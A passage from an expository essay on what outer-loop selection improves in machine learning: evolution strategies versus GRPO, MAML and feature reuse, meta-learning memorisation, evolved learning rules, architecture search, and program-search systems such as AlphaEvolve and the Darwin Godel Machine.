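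The two methods nevertheless reached similar accuracy. After training on one task each, the evolution strategy scored 75.1 percent on Countdown and GRPO scored 74.5 percent. On chemistry questions, they scored 68.1 and 74.9 percent. With three times as many updates, the evolution strategy did better than GRPO on all four tasks. Hoy and colleagues also mixed the weights of the two trained models in different proportions, and the mixtures worked about as well as either model. So despite the large difference in their weights, the models don't seem to have solved the tasks in incompatible ways.

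The models also differed somewhat in their other abilities. After training on all four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy's model fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent on a general knowledge test, while GRPO's rose to 78.3 percent. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3. Training on other tasks with the evolution strategy also raised chemistry accuracy from 63 to about 69 percent before any chemistry training, which rarely happened with GRPO.

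So changing the selector did change some of what the models gained and lost, even when their accuracy on the trained task was similar. The cause is less certain. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that nobody has established that the distance the weights move generally predicts forgetting, let alone causes it. None of these comparisons tested how much data the trained models would need to learn something new, so they don't show whether either method improved a learning mechanism.

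Researchers can also combine evolution and gradient training, which makes it harder to treat them as opposites. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), randomly altered copies of a model each produce an answer, and a majority vote stands in for the correct one. The program then trains the model to make the better answers more likely, instead of averaging the random changes made to the copies.

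### Why the equations can't separate mechanism from content

The equations work for any trait, so we can't tell what a process selects from the fact that it follows them. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Frank (2017) derives the Price equation from the definition of an average and notes that the trait *z* can be "height, or energy level, or any quantity". One of his examples is how people travel.

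The trait in the three-bird example could be the strength of a bird's prior, which affects how quickly it learns about every new animal. It could also be how dangerous the bird thinks brown snakes are. With the same shares and fitnesses, the trait's average rises by 0.061 in both cases, although the first change improves a learning mechanism and the second adds content.

Observing which traits change doesn't show which ones selection acts on, because selection on one trait can change another. Suppose only the strength of the prior affects fitness, but birds with stronger priors also tend to fear snakes more (a heritable covariance of 0.3). Lande's equation then gives a rise in fear of 0.3 × 0.091, or about 0.027.

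Plain gradient descent doesn't have this complication, since each parameter moves according to its own gradient. But that gradient measures only how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. If a weight that helps a network adapt to new inputs has the same gradient as a weight that stores the shape of a particular 7, one update changes both by the same amount.

To tell the two weights apart, someone would have to change each one and measure how much data the network then needs for new tasks. The equations also take the measure of success as given, and that measure can reward very different things in different kinds of training. A bird's survival may depend on how quickly it learns, but the digit network's loss depends only on how well it performs with its current weights.

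## What meta-learning selects

An outer loop in meta-learning scores a learner by its performance after learning, so it favors anything that improves that performance. This could be a better way of learning or a starting point that already contains most of the answer. Experiments with a well-known method suggest that the result depends on how much the tasks differ and on which parts of the learner the outer loop can change.

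### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method, usually known as MAML. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that gradient descent can train. The earlier example of an outer loop that prepares a network for unfamiliar animals was a case of MAML. In symbols, each round has two steps:

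1. **Inner loop.** The program fits parameters to each task's labelled pictures, starting from the initialisation θ. With one update, the fitted parameters for task *i* are θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where α is the step size.
2. **Outer loop.** The program adds up the losses of the fitted parameters on new pictures and updates the initialisation: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is the outer loop's step size.

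The last step takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the initialisation, although the loss depends on the fitted parameters. The program therefore has to calculate how a slightly different initialisation would have changed the result of the inner loop, which means differentiating through updates that already contain a gradient.

In the basic version, the learning rule is ordinary gradient descent with a step size that an engineer chooses. The outer loop can change only the starting parameters, although Finn and colleagues mention that it could learn the step size too. They describe two ways that good starting parameters could help. The parameters might contain features that suit many tasks, so the network needs only small changes, mostly in its last layer. That sounds like useful content. Or the loss might be very sensitive to the parameters, so that a small change brings a large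 improvement, which sounds more like a better learning mechanism.

### A one-parameter example

We can see when each kind of improvement pays off in an invented example with one parameter. Suppose each task has the loss ½(θ − c)², where the best value *c* differs between tasks. The gradient is θ − c, so one inner update multiplies the distance to the best value by 1 − α. The average loss after the update, which is the outer loss, is

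½(1 − α)² × [the mean of (θ − c)²]

The mean of (θ − c)² equals (θ − m)² + V, where *m* is the average of the best values and *V* is their variance. The outer gradients are therefore

- for the start: (1 − α)²(θ − m)
- for the step size: −(1 − α)[(θ − m)² + V]

The first gradient moves the start towards *m*, the average answer. Once the start reaches *m*, the gradient for the step size is −(1 − α)V, which is proportional to the variance. The table shows the size of that gradient when the step size is 0.1. In each case, the gradient increases the step size.

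| Best values of the tasks | Variance | Pressure on the step size with a start at 0 | Pressure once the start reaches the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 and −7 | 25 | 26.1 | 22.5 |

When the tasks are identical, the outer loop favours faster learning only until the starting point reaches the answer. This resembles genetic assimilation, in which an inherited answer removes the need to learn. But if the step size reaches 1 first, a single update solves every task from any starting point, so there is no pressure to find a better one.

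Real tasks supply only a few examples, which can be misleading. Suppose the examples in each task give an estimate of *c*, the task's best value, with a random error of variance *s*². Once the learner starts at the average of *c* across tasks, the best step size is V / (V + *s*²), where V is the variance of *c* across tasks. If *s*² is 0.67, the best step size is 0.5 for the tasks with best values of 2, 3 and 4, and about 0.97 for those with 3 and −7. For identical tasks it is 0, so the outer loop selects against learning, because the learner already has the answer and learning can only add errors.

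The strength of a Bayesian prior involves the same trade-off, since it should be high when new cases are much like old ones. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) similarly describes MAML's initialisation as the assumptions a model makes about its tasks. But the one-parameter learner is a simplification, because its start and step size are separate numbers, whereas a network's starting weights can also affect how fast it learns.

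### Rapid learning and feature reuse

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested which of the two explanations of MAML was right. They divided a network into its last layer, the head, and all the earlier layers, the body. The body turns a picture into features, and the head uses them to choose a label. In rapid learning, the inner loop greatly changes the features for each task, whereas in feature reuse, the initialisation already contains good features and the inner loop hardly changes them.

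The head has to change in any case, because one output unit might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The network can't match its outputs to classes without the labelled pictures, so the question was what happened in the body.

Their main benchmark was MiniImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs. Each task had five classes, with one or five labelled pictures per class, so guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. The body had four layers. Raghu and colleagues made two kinds of measurement:

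- **Freezing layers.** After normal MAML training, they stopped the inner loop from changing the body on new tasks. Accuracy fell only from 46.9 to 46.3 percent with one picture per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 percent with five.
- **Comparing features.** They measured how similar each layer's activity was before and after the inner loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method looks for combinations of units in the two versions that vary together as closely as possible. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head scored below 0.5.

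They found the same pattern a third of the way through training. They then simplified MAML so that the inner loop changed only the head, both in training and on new tasks, and called this ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". In another version, NIL, they removed the head after training and labelled each new picture according to which labelled pictures had the most similar features. Omniglot, the other benchmark in the table, consists of handwritten characters, with 20 classes per task.

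| Accuracy (%) | MiniImageNet, 1 picture per class | MiniImageNet, 5 pictures | Omniglot, 1 picture | Omniglot, 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAML** | 46.9 | 63.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| **ANIL** | 46.7 | 61.5 | 96.2 | 98.0 |
| **NIL** | 48.0 | 62.2 | 96.7 | 98.0 |

ANIL also did about as well as MAML or better on three reinforcement learning tasks, and each training update was 1.7 times as fast. Adapting the body added very little, which is strong evidence for feature reuse on these benchmarks.

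The features MAML selected were both learned content and part of a mechanism for learning about photographs. The network learned them from particular photographs, and they then let it learn a new class from very few pictures. The ability to read is similar, since people learn it and then use it to learn other things.

Raghu and colleagues also used the NIL method, with one picture per class, to compare features from different kinds of training. Features from MAML gave 48.4 percent accuracy. Features from ordinary training, in which a network learned to classify all the training pictures at once, gave 39.7 percent, and untrained random features gave 32.9 percent. In this one comparison on one benchmark, scoring a network by how well it learns seemed to produce features that were better for learning.

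### Forcing the features to change

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) argues that feature reuse works well only when new tasks resemble the training tasks. Its inner loop updates the body and freezes the head, the reverse of ANIL, so the features have to change to fit the head.

BOIL usually did better. With five pictures per class, it scored 66.5 percent on MiniImageNet, compared with 61.8 for MAML and 63.0 for ANIL. On photographs of different models of car, it scored 75.2 percent, compared with 53.2 for MAML and 62.0 for ANIL. When Oh and colleagues trained networks on cars and tested them on MiniImageNet with one picture per class, BOIL scored 33.7 percent, MAML 27.0 and ANIL 28.7. They acknowledge that their settings favored BOIL, but report that it still had the best results when each method had settings that suited it.

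These results don't contradict Raghu and colleagues, who studied what MAML does, not what would work best. They also don't clearly show that changing features is what helps with unfamiliar tasks. ANIL never changes its features in the inner loop, yet with one picture per class it beat MAML in seven of the eight comparisons where the training and test pictures came from different datasets.

BOIL shows that initial parameters can affect learning even when they stay frozen in the inner loop. In a tiny network with output *ab*, *a* could be the head and *b* the body, with loss ½(ab − c)². If the inner loop changes only *b*, one update with step size α moves the output by a fraction αa² of its distance from *c*. When α is 0.1, this is 10 percent of the distance if *a* is 1 and 90 percent if *a* is 3. The outer loop could raise *a* from 1 to 3 and divide *b* by 3, which would leave the initial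 output unchanged. This would have the same effect on learning as raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.9.

Something similar may happen in larger networks. *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (Arnold, Iqbal and Sha, 2019) reports that networks adapted better with extra linear layers, even though these layers didn't let the networks compute anything new. The paper argues that the upper layers transform the gradients of the lower layers, much as an optimiser would. If so, MAML can improve how a network learns without changing the learning rule in the training program.

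The result of meta-learning also depends on what the outer loop can change. In *Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022), the outer loop left a network's random starting weights unchanged and chose which connections to keep. The inner loop still used gradient descent. During MAML training, the inner loop's gradients for the last layer of the body shrank almost to zero, but with Meta-ticket they stayed larger, so the features kept adapting to each task. In one test, large networks trained on MiniImageNet with each method had to identify bird species from five labelled pictures of each. The Meta-ticket network scored 63.3 percent and the MAML network 46.5 percent. With small networks, however, Meta-ticket tended to do worse than MAML.

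Most of this debate took place between 2019 and 2022, and the early experiments used small networks. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) still lists MAML's difficulty with deeper networks as a limitation, and notes that the original experiments used at most four layers. It changes the architecture instead of the algorithm, and reports that a redesigned version of a standard image network is better suited to rapid adaptation when trained with MAML. Feature reuse is therefore well supported for MAML on small image benchmarks, but may not hold for meta-learning in general.

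### Tasks that a network can memorise

In the one-parameter example, the pressure to learn disappeared when the tasks were identical. It can also disappear when the tasks differ but the network can tell from the input which task it faces. Yin, Tucker and colleagues call this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019).

In one example, a network has to judge how far an object has turned from its normal position. For each task, it gets a few pictures of one object, labelled with the angle, and has to give the angle in a new picture. For an unfamiliar object, this is impossible without the labelled pictures, because the new picture alone doesn't show which position counts as normal. But if there are only a few objects in training, the network can learn to recognise each one and memorise its normal position. It then does well on every training task without using the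 labelled pictures, and fails on new objects.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as the case where the labelled examples have no effect on the answer, given the question and the shared parameters. In MAML, the outer loop can settle on initial parameters that already solve every training task, so the inner loop barely changes them. Gradient descent can still change the network on a new task, but the network may learn badly because training did not prepare it to learn from a few examples.

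Image benchmarks usually prevent this by shuffling the labels. Five classes can be matched to five output units in 120 ways, and the program picks one at random for each task. A network that ignores the labelled pictures will be right only 20 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive, because no single function can solve them all. Mery and Kawecki did much the same to their fruit flies by moving the quinine from one fruit to the other each generation, so no inborn preference could help for long.

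Shuffling also helps explain why the head and body behaved so differently in the experiments by Raghu and colleagues. The benchmark forced only the head to learn something new in every task. With different tasks, the same algorithm could have divided the learning between head and body differently.

Some tasks don't allow shuffling. For example, a system that suggests medicines can't train on random pairings of symptoms and prescriptions. Yin and colleagues instead penalise the information that the outer loop stores in parameters the inner loop doesn't change. If these parameters can't hold all the answers, the network has to use the labelled examples. The penalty is a bit like the genomic bottleneck, where a small genome limits how many answers an animal can inherit. They report that standard methods did little better than chance on some tasks that were not mutually exclusive, and that the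 penalty greatly improved performance.

Some memorisation is useful, because meta-learning depends on information that tasks share. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) treats memorisation as a problem only when a model relies on shared information so heavily that it fails on new tasks.

### Evolving a learning rule

The philosopher David Chalmers set up the opposite arrangement to MAML long before MAML existed. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used genomes that encoded a learning rule and nothing about the starting weights, which were random. The networks were simple, with between two and seven inputs connected directly to one output. The rule could use four pieces of information about each connection:

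- the activity of the input, *a*
- the activity of the output, *o*
- the correct output, *t*
- the current weight, *w*

The change in the weight was a weighted sum of these four numbers and their six pairwise products. A genome of 35 bits set the ten coefficients and an overall scale, which allows about 34 billion genomes. One of them encodes

Δw = 8a(t − o)

This is a version of the delta rule, which people had already invented. If the input and the correct output are both 1 and the network produces 0.75, the weight rises by 2. If the input is 0, the weight stays the same, because that connection did not contribute to the error.

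Chalmers wrote 30 tasks, such as detecting whether the fifth input was on or recognising one particular pattern, and typically used 20 of them in a run. The program scored each learning rule by how well networks performed after using it for a set time, and better rules were more likely to contribute to the next generation. The first rules were essentially useless, but several successful ones evolved, including the delta rule. Chalmers acknowledges that he knew a good rule existed for these networks and chose an encoding that could express it. The evolutionary search therefore had to find a good rule in a space that already contained one, which is easier than inventing a new kind of rule.

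Because every network started from random weights, the genome couldn't store the weights that solved a particular task. But a learning rule can also contain content. Chalmers's space of rules includes Δw = a, which strengthens the connection from every active input, whatever the correct output is. If the correct output were always 1, this rule would do well without feedback because it would contain the answer, but it would fail on varied tasks. Chalmers likewise expected innate solutions to evolve in a fairly static environment, and general learning mechanisms in a diverse and unpredictable one.

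In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues later applied the idea to far larger systems, using the experience of many agents in many environments to develop a new rule for reinforcement learning. The rule did better than existing rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it also beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. The second result matters more here because a rule that only contained facts about Atari games would be unlikely to help elsewhere.

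### Learning with frozen weights

An outer loop can also select a learning mechanism even when the inner loop changes no weights. *Learning and evolution* describes work by Yamauchi and Beer (1995), who evolved networks with looping connections that appeared to learn from rewards although their weights stayed fixed.

A single unit is enough to show how this is possible. Suppose that at each step, the unit's new activity is

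h′ = 0.9h + 0.1x

where *h* is its previous activity and *x* is the latest input. We can also write this as h′ = h − 0.1(h − x), which is gradient descent on the loss ½(h − x)² with a step size of 0.1. The unit learns the typical value of its recent inputs and stores it as activity. Its two weights work as a learning rule, even though they look just like any other weights. An outer loop that changed them both to 0.5 would make the unit learn faster.

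Neural network researchers often reserve "learning" for lasting changes in weights and call this kind of adaptation "memory". This distinction matters less under the functional test, because in both cases the weights determine how the network responds to new data. In-context learning, in which language models adapt to examples in their input, is similar but happens on a much larger scale.

### Survival as a measure of learning

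Grimmer wants to use meta-learning to address an old dispute in philosophy. Nativists think that much of the mind's structure is inborn and suited to particular subjects, such as language. Empiricists think that people start with little and learn mostly by general-purpose methods. Engineers usually start a neural network with random weights and write its learning rule by hand, so Grimmer argues that they have built empiricism in without testing it, even though the success of these networks can seem to support it. He proposes letting an outer loop change both the starting weights and the learning rule, to see which one it improves.

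The survival of his birds provides the measure of success. If a bird faces *N* attacks, numbered from 0, fails in attack *n* with probability *fₙ* and dies from each failure with probability ε, its chance of surviving childhood is

(1 − εf₀) × (1 − εf₁) × … × (1 − εf_N₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the bird's log-fitness is the sum of its log-chances of surviving each attack. Grimmer points out that this sum has the same form as the objective in MAML++, a later variant of MAML. MAML scores performance only at the end of the inner loop, while MAML++ adds up scores throughout it. Of two birds that end up equally good, MAML++ therefore favours the one that makes fewer mistakes while learning.

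Counting every attack also makes the start more important. In the one-parameter example, a step size of 1 removed all pressure to improve the start. But a bird faces its first attack before it has learned anything, so a better start helps it however quickly it learns. Grimmer also considers birds that can breed after every attack. For these birds, if failures are rarely fatal, the harm from failing attack *n* is proportional to 1 − n/N. With ten attacks, the first failure does ten times as much harm as the last, because a bird that dies early misses more chances to breed.

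### Splitting the outer gradient

Grimmer then separates the outer gradient into two parts. A gene can affect the bird's chance of surviving an attack by changing its starting parameters θ₀ or by changing its learning rule *A*. If φ is the genotype and *Lₙ* is the log-chance of surviving attack *n*, the gradient of log-fitness is

Σₙ (∂Lₙ/∂θₙ)(∂θₙ/∂θ₀)(∂θ₀/∂φ) + Σₙ Σₗ (∂Lₙ/∂θₙ)(∂θₙ/∂θₗ₊₁)(∂A/∂φ)ₗ

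where the last sum covers every update *l* that the bird made before attack *n*. The first part works backwards from each attack to the start. It asks how the bird's parameters should have been different at that moment, how a different start would have produced that difference, and which genetic change would have produced that start. The second part goes back only as far as each update, and asks which genetic change would have made the learning rule produce a better one.

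For the one-parameter learner, suppose the best values are 2, 3 and 4, the step size is 0.1, and each life has one trial before learning and one after a single update. When the learner starts at 0, the gradient is 5.4 for the starting value and 8.7 for the step size. When it starts at 3, the gradients are 0 and 0.6. The split therefore shows whether selection would improve the starting value or the step size at that moment, and the answer changes as the learner evolves.

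It is tempting to treat the first part as selection for content and the second as selection for mechanism, but the examples above show why this doesn't work:

- **A start can work as a learning rule.** In the network with output a × b, a larger starting value for *a* had the same effect as a larger step size. In the single unit with frozen weights, the weights were the learning rule. Grimmer's split would count improvements to any of these as improvements to the start.
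- **A learning rule can contain an answer.** The rule Δw = a encodes the answer "always on", but the split would count it as an improvement to the learning rule.

The starting point and the learning rule don't match nativism and empiricism, and Grimmer doesn't say they do. He suggests that a starting point might be useful because it is already close to a good answer, or because it begins a fixed path that learning will follow. The learning rule could also evolve to keep learning on such a path, or to time the stages of a bird's development. He counts all of these as nativist adaptations. Only changes that help with many different subjects would count as empiricist, and finding them requires an environment that contains many subjects.

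The split is closer to the location test because it records whether a gene acts on the starting parameters or on the rule. Finding out whether selection has improved learning would still require the functional test.

The framework is also less neutral than its name suggests. Grimmer acknowledges that the contest takes place within a fixed architecture. The outcome also depends on how genes encode the start and the rule, because he assumes that mutation changes every gene by the same typical amount. If the step size were one-tenth of a gene's value, changing the gene would have a tenth of the effect on fitness, so selection would change the gene a tenth as fast. Each change in the gene would also move the step size only a tenth as far. Selection would therefore change the step size 100 times more slowly than if the gene encoded it directly, even in the same environment.

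Grimmer leaves simulating this contest to future work. He suggests a simulation based on the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person learns from. Grimmer estimates that about 730 billion words passed through an unbroken line of parents and children over the last 100,000 years. He would therefore apply the word limit only to the inner loop, let the outer loop use far more data, and test the result on languages not in that data. The value of the test would depend on which languages were chosen, because an outer loop that had mostly stored facts about Spanish would still help a learner with Portuguese.

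## What architecture search and program search select

In architecture search, the outer loop changes the network's layout, which Grimmer's model keeps fixed. An engineer usually fixes the learning rule, and each network starts with random weights. Because the layout persists while the weights are replaced, it looks like part of the learning mechanism, but it can also store answers. A search over computer programs can retain a solution, a way of learning, or the program that does the searching.

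### How a program searches for a layout

A basic architecture search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a layout from a set of allowed layouts, called the search space.
2. Train a network with that layout.
3. Score the trained network on validation examples, which it did not see in training.
4. Use the score to decide which layouts to keep, change or try next.

The last step can use evolution, reinforcement learning or many other methods. The training makes the search slow. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) report in *DARTS* that earlier searches had taken 2,000 to 3,150 days of processor time to find leading layouts for classifying photographs.

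DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, makes this much faster by using gradient descent to choose the layout. A choice between separate operations has no gradient, so DARTS begins with a mixture of all of them. Each link in the layout might combine a small filter, a larger filter and an operation that passes its input on unchanged. Every operation *o* has a score αₒ, and its share of the mixture is

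exp(αₒ) / (sum of exp(α) over all the operations)

Two operations that score 1 and 0 get shares of 73 and 27 percent. The program then alternates between changing the scores to lower the loss on validation examples and changing the ordinary weights to lower the loss on training examples. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the weights, and trains a larger network with the chosen layout from scratch.

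The aim is to find the α that minimises

L_val(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) is the set of weights that training would produce with layout α. This is the same nested structure as meta-learning, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents DARTS in this way. Training fully after every change to the layout would take too long, so DARTS looks only one training step ahead.

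Liu and colleagues illustrate the look-ahead with an example in which one number, *w*, stands for the weights and another, α, stands for the layout. The training loss is (*w* − α)², so training brings *w* to α. The validation loss is α*w* − 2α + 1, which becomes (α − 1)² once *w* equals α, so the best layout is α = 1. A search that treats *w* as fixed settles at α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 rather than 0. Looking one step ahead with a step size of 0.5 finds α = 1, because that step takes *w* all the way to α. The look-ahead therefore scores a layout by the weights it would learn rather than the weights it has now. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the look-ahead reduced the error from 3.00 to 2.76 percent.

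Training the layout and the weights on separate examples also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained both on the same examples, the error was 3.56 or 4.16 percent, depending on the method, which was higher than the 3.29 percent from a random search. They suspect that the layout overfitted, adapting to the particular training examples instead of helping the weights learn.

### What convolution contributes

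Convolution, a layout that people designed, shows how the functional test applies to architecture. Each middle unit in the digit network has a separate weight for every pixel, so learning to detect a vertical stroke in one corner doesn't help a unit detect the same stroke elsewhere. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position. A 5-by-5 grid has 25 weights and a bias, and it fits into a 28-by-28 picture in 576 positions. If each of those 576 outputs had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 451,584 weights.

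Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are worth combining (locality) and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears (translation). These assumptions let a network learn about a pattern from examples in different positions. Convolution is therefore part of the learning mechanism, because it affects how much data a network needs for a new set of pictures.

A convolutional layout also contains information about the world, as a prior does. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the digit network would learn about as well as before, because its layout doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would lose most of its advantage. But convolution contains no information about the shape of a 7, and the same layout can help with faces or birds.

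### Layouts that work without trained weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, tested whether a layout could contain the solution to a task. In their view, ordinary architecture search finds "merely a better substrate for the weights to inhabit". They removed weight training from the search by giving every connection in a network the same weight. Their program worked as follows:

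1. It started with small networks that had only a few connections between inputs and outputs.
2. It tested each network with six shared weights: −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.
3. It ranked the networks mainly by their average performance and how few connections they had.
4. It made new networks from the best ones by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing the function that a unit applied.

They used three simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, walking on two legs over uneven ground, and driving a car around a track. For the driving task, a separately trained vision network turned each picture into 16 numbers. The table compares the best layouts they found with standard hand-designed ones by average score over 100 trials.

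| Task | Layout | Separate random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pole** | Searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| | Hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| **Walking** | Searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| | Hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| **Driving** | Searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| | Hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

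One random number contains no information about how to balance a pole, so the 515 points must come from the layout. In a simplified piece of the cart's controller, the cart's position *x* can pass through one connection, a unit that reverses its sign, and another connection. If both connections share a weight *w*, the force is −w²x, which pushes the cart back towards the centre for any *w* except zero. If they have separate weights *a* and *b*, the force is −abx, which pushes the cart the wrong way whenever *a* and *b* have opposite signs. This fits the poor scores in the column for separate random weights.

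Gaier and Ha also applied the method to handwritten digits. The layout found by the search classified an average of 82.0 percent of digits correctly with a random shared weight, 91.9 percent with the best shared weight, and 94.2 percent after training. A small convolutional network reaches 99.3 percent.

These layouts are learned content by the functional test, because a search on a different task would have produced a different layout. It is less clear whether they are also learning mechanisms. After full training, the searched and hand-designed layouts scored similarly on the three control tasks. Gaier and Ha suggest that their layouts would be quick to fine-tune for new tasks, but they did not compare how much data the two kinds of layout needed.

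Selecting connections can replace training the weights in a standard network. The method in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gives every connection a score and uses only those with the highest scores. Training changes the scores but not the random weights. The chosen connections depend on those particular weights, whereas Gaier and Ha's layouts work across a range of values for a single weight shared by all connections. In both cases, the pattern of connections holds what the system learned from the data, so we can't assume that the weights hold the content and the layout holds the mechanism.

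### Inherited and shared weights

If every proposed layout starts from random weights, each new network has to learn everything again, like the young of Grimmer's birds.

Many searches save computation by keeping some of what earlier networks learned. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes two ways to do this. A program can build each new layout from a network it has already trained, or use one set of weights for all the layouts. These and similar shortcuts take about 1/10 to 1/1,000 of the computation needed to train each network fully, but they measure a layout's true performance less accurately.

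Building on a trained parent is Lamarckian inheritance, because the new network inherits what its parent learned. Shared weights fit the term more loosely, because every layout draws on a common pool and may have no particular parent. In both cases, a layout's score partly reflects earlier learning. Suppose layout A would reach 95 percent accuracy if trained alone and layout B would reach 94 percent. If most earlier candidates resembled B, the shared weights may suit B better. B would then score higher, and the search would keep the worse layout.

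DARTS also shares weights. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) notes that all the layouts in its mixture use one set of weights, and that DARTS approximates full training with a single gradient step. Liu and colleagues retrain the final layout from random weights, so its final score doesn't include learning inherited from the search. But the search weights still influenced which layout was selected.

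### Random search as a comparison

A good final network layout doesn't show that the search method was responsible for it. Li and Talwalkar compared several leading methods with random search, which picks layouts at random from the search space and keeps the best. They saved time by stopping the training of unpromising networks early. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, which used reinforcement learning. DARTS was slightly better at 2.76 percent.

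Li and Talwalkar also tested networks that predict the next word in a text. Random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS reached 56.3, where lower perplexity means better predictions. Random search with shared weights beat all previously published architecture searches on this benchmark and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10. None of the 12 recent conference papers they examined came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

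Random search does well partly because people design the search space. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that the random search experiments used spaces already known to contain many good architectures. By including convolutions and other proven operations, engineers had done much of the selection before the program started.

Later evidence was more favourable to search. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) used larger and harder search spaces for recognising and locating objects in photographs. They found that efficient searches could do substantially better than random search on some large, realistic tasks, though the advantage depended on the problem.

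Transfer to new data is better evidence about learning than a score on the original data. Liu and colleagues took the DARTS layout found on CIFAR-10 and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where its error was 26.7 percent. MobileNet, a hand-designed network with a similar computing budget, had an error of 29.4 percent, so the layout was also useful for learning about other photographs. Transfer was weaker for text. The layout that DARTS found for one text collection had a perplexity of 55.7 there, compared with 58.8 for a standard hand-designed network. On a second collection, it did worse than the standard network, with a perplexity of 69.6 compared with 66.0, so part of its advantage may have been specific to the text used in the search.

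### Searches over programs

An outer loop can also change code, which can express layouts, learning rules and much else. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an early search for whole machine-learning algorithms. The search began with empty programs, changed them at random and periodically selected those that performed best. It rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. It retained a learning procedure, as did the search that discovered a new reinforcement learning rule.

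The search could also adapt the procedure to the type of task. When a task needed protection against overfitting, the search found operations similar to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the network had to learn quickly, the search produced a decreasing step size. These changes affect how the program learns from any data, but they also contain information about the conditions in which it evolved.

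AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, usually retains a solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model proposes changes to programs from a database, the evaluator runs the changed programs, and the best correct ones go back into the database. The system preserves some variety so that one early success doesn't take over.

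*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the population as programs that each encode "a potential solution to a given problem". According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has been applied to problems such as scheduling jobs in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. Faster matrix multiplication speeds up training but doesn't reduce the number of examples a network needs, so under the functional test it is a better tool for running a learning mechanism rather than a better mechanism. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

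The loop does not change the language model. The model's proposals draw on what it has already learned about code, so the variation is much less blind than mutation.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined what changes during such searches, using 121 recorded runs across four systems, five language models and 16 tasks. The most common edits adjusted numbers in a program, such as a step size or a limit on the number of attempts. Edits to the program's structure were less common but more likely to improve the score.

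They then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, kept their structure fixed, and tuned their numbers automatically, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one case, the run had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. Late progress in these runs seems to have consisted largely of finding better numbers for an existing structure. The searches also restored deleted code. Typically, about 30 percent of the lines a run added were identical to ones previously deleted from the same program's ancestors.

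### Searching for a better searcher

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an archive of AI coding agents that can edit their own code. In each round, the system selects parents from the archive, the parents produce modified versions of themselves, and successful new agents can become parents later. The system tests each change, unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

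The retained agents carry out part of the search by editing themselves, and an agent that edits code better may also be better at editing itself. But the agents can't change how the archive works or how parents are selected, because the outermost loop is still a fixed program that people wrote.

A high score on coding tasks also doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce good successors. Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of the tasks and its descendants average 45 percent, while agent B solves 40 percent and its descendants average 60 percent. A search that scores agents only by their own performance would select A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, uses a measure based on clades, groups of an ancestor and all its descendants. Such a measure could rank B higher, so it comes closer to selecting for the ability to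 improve.

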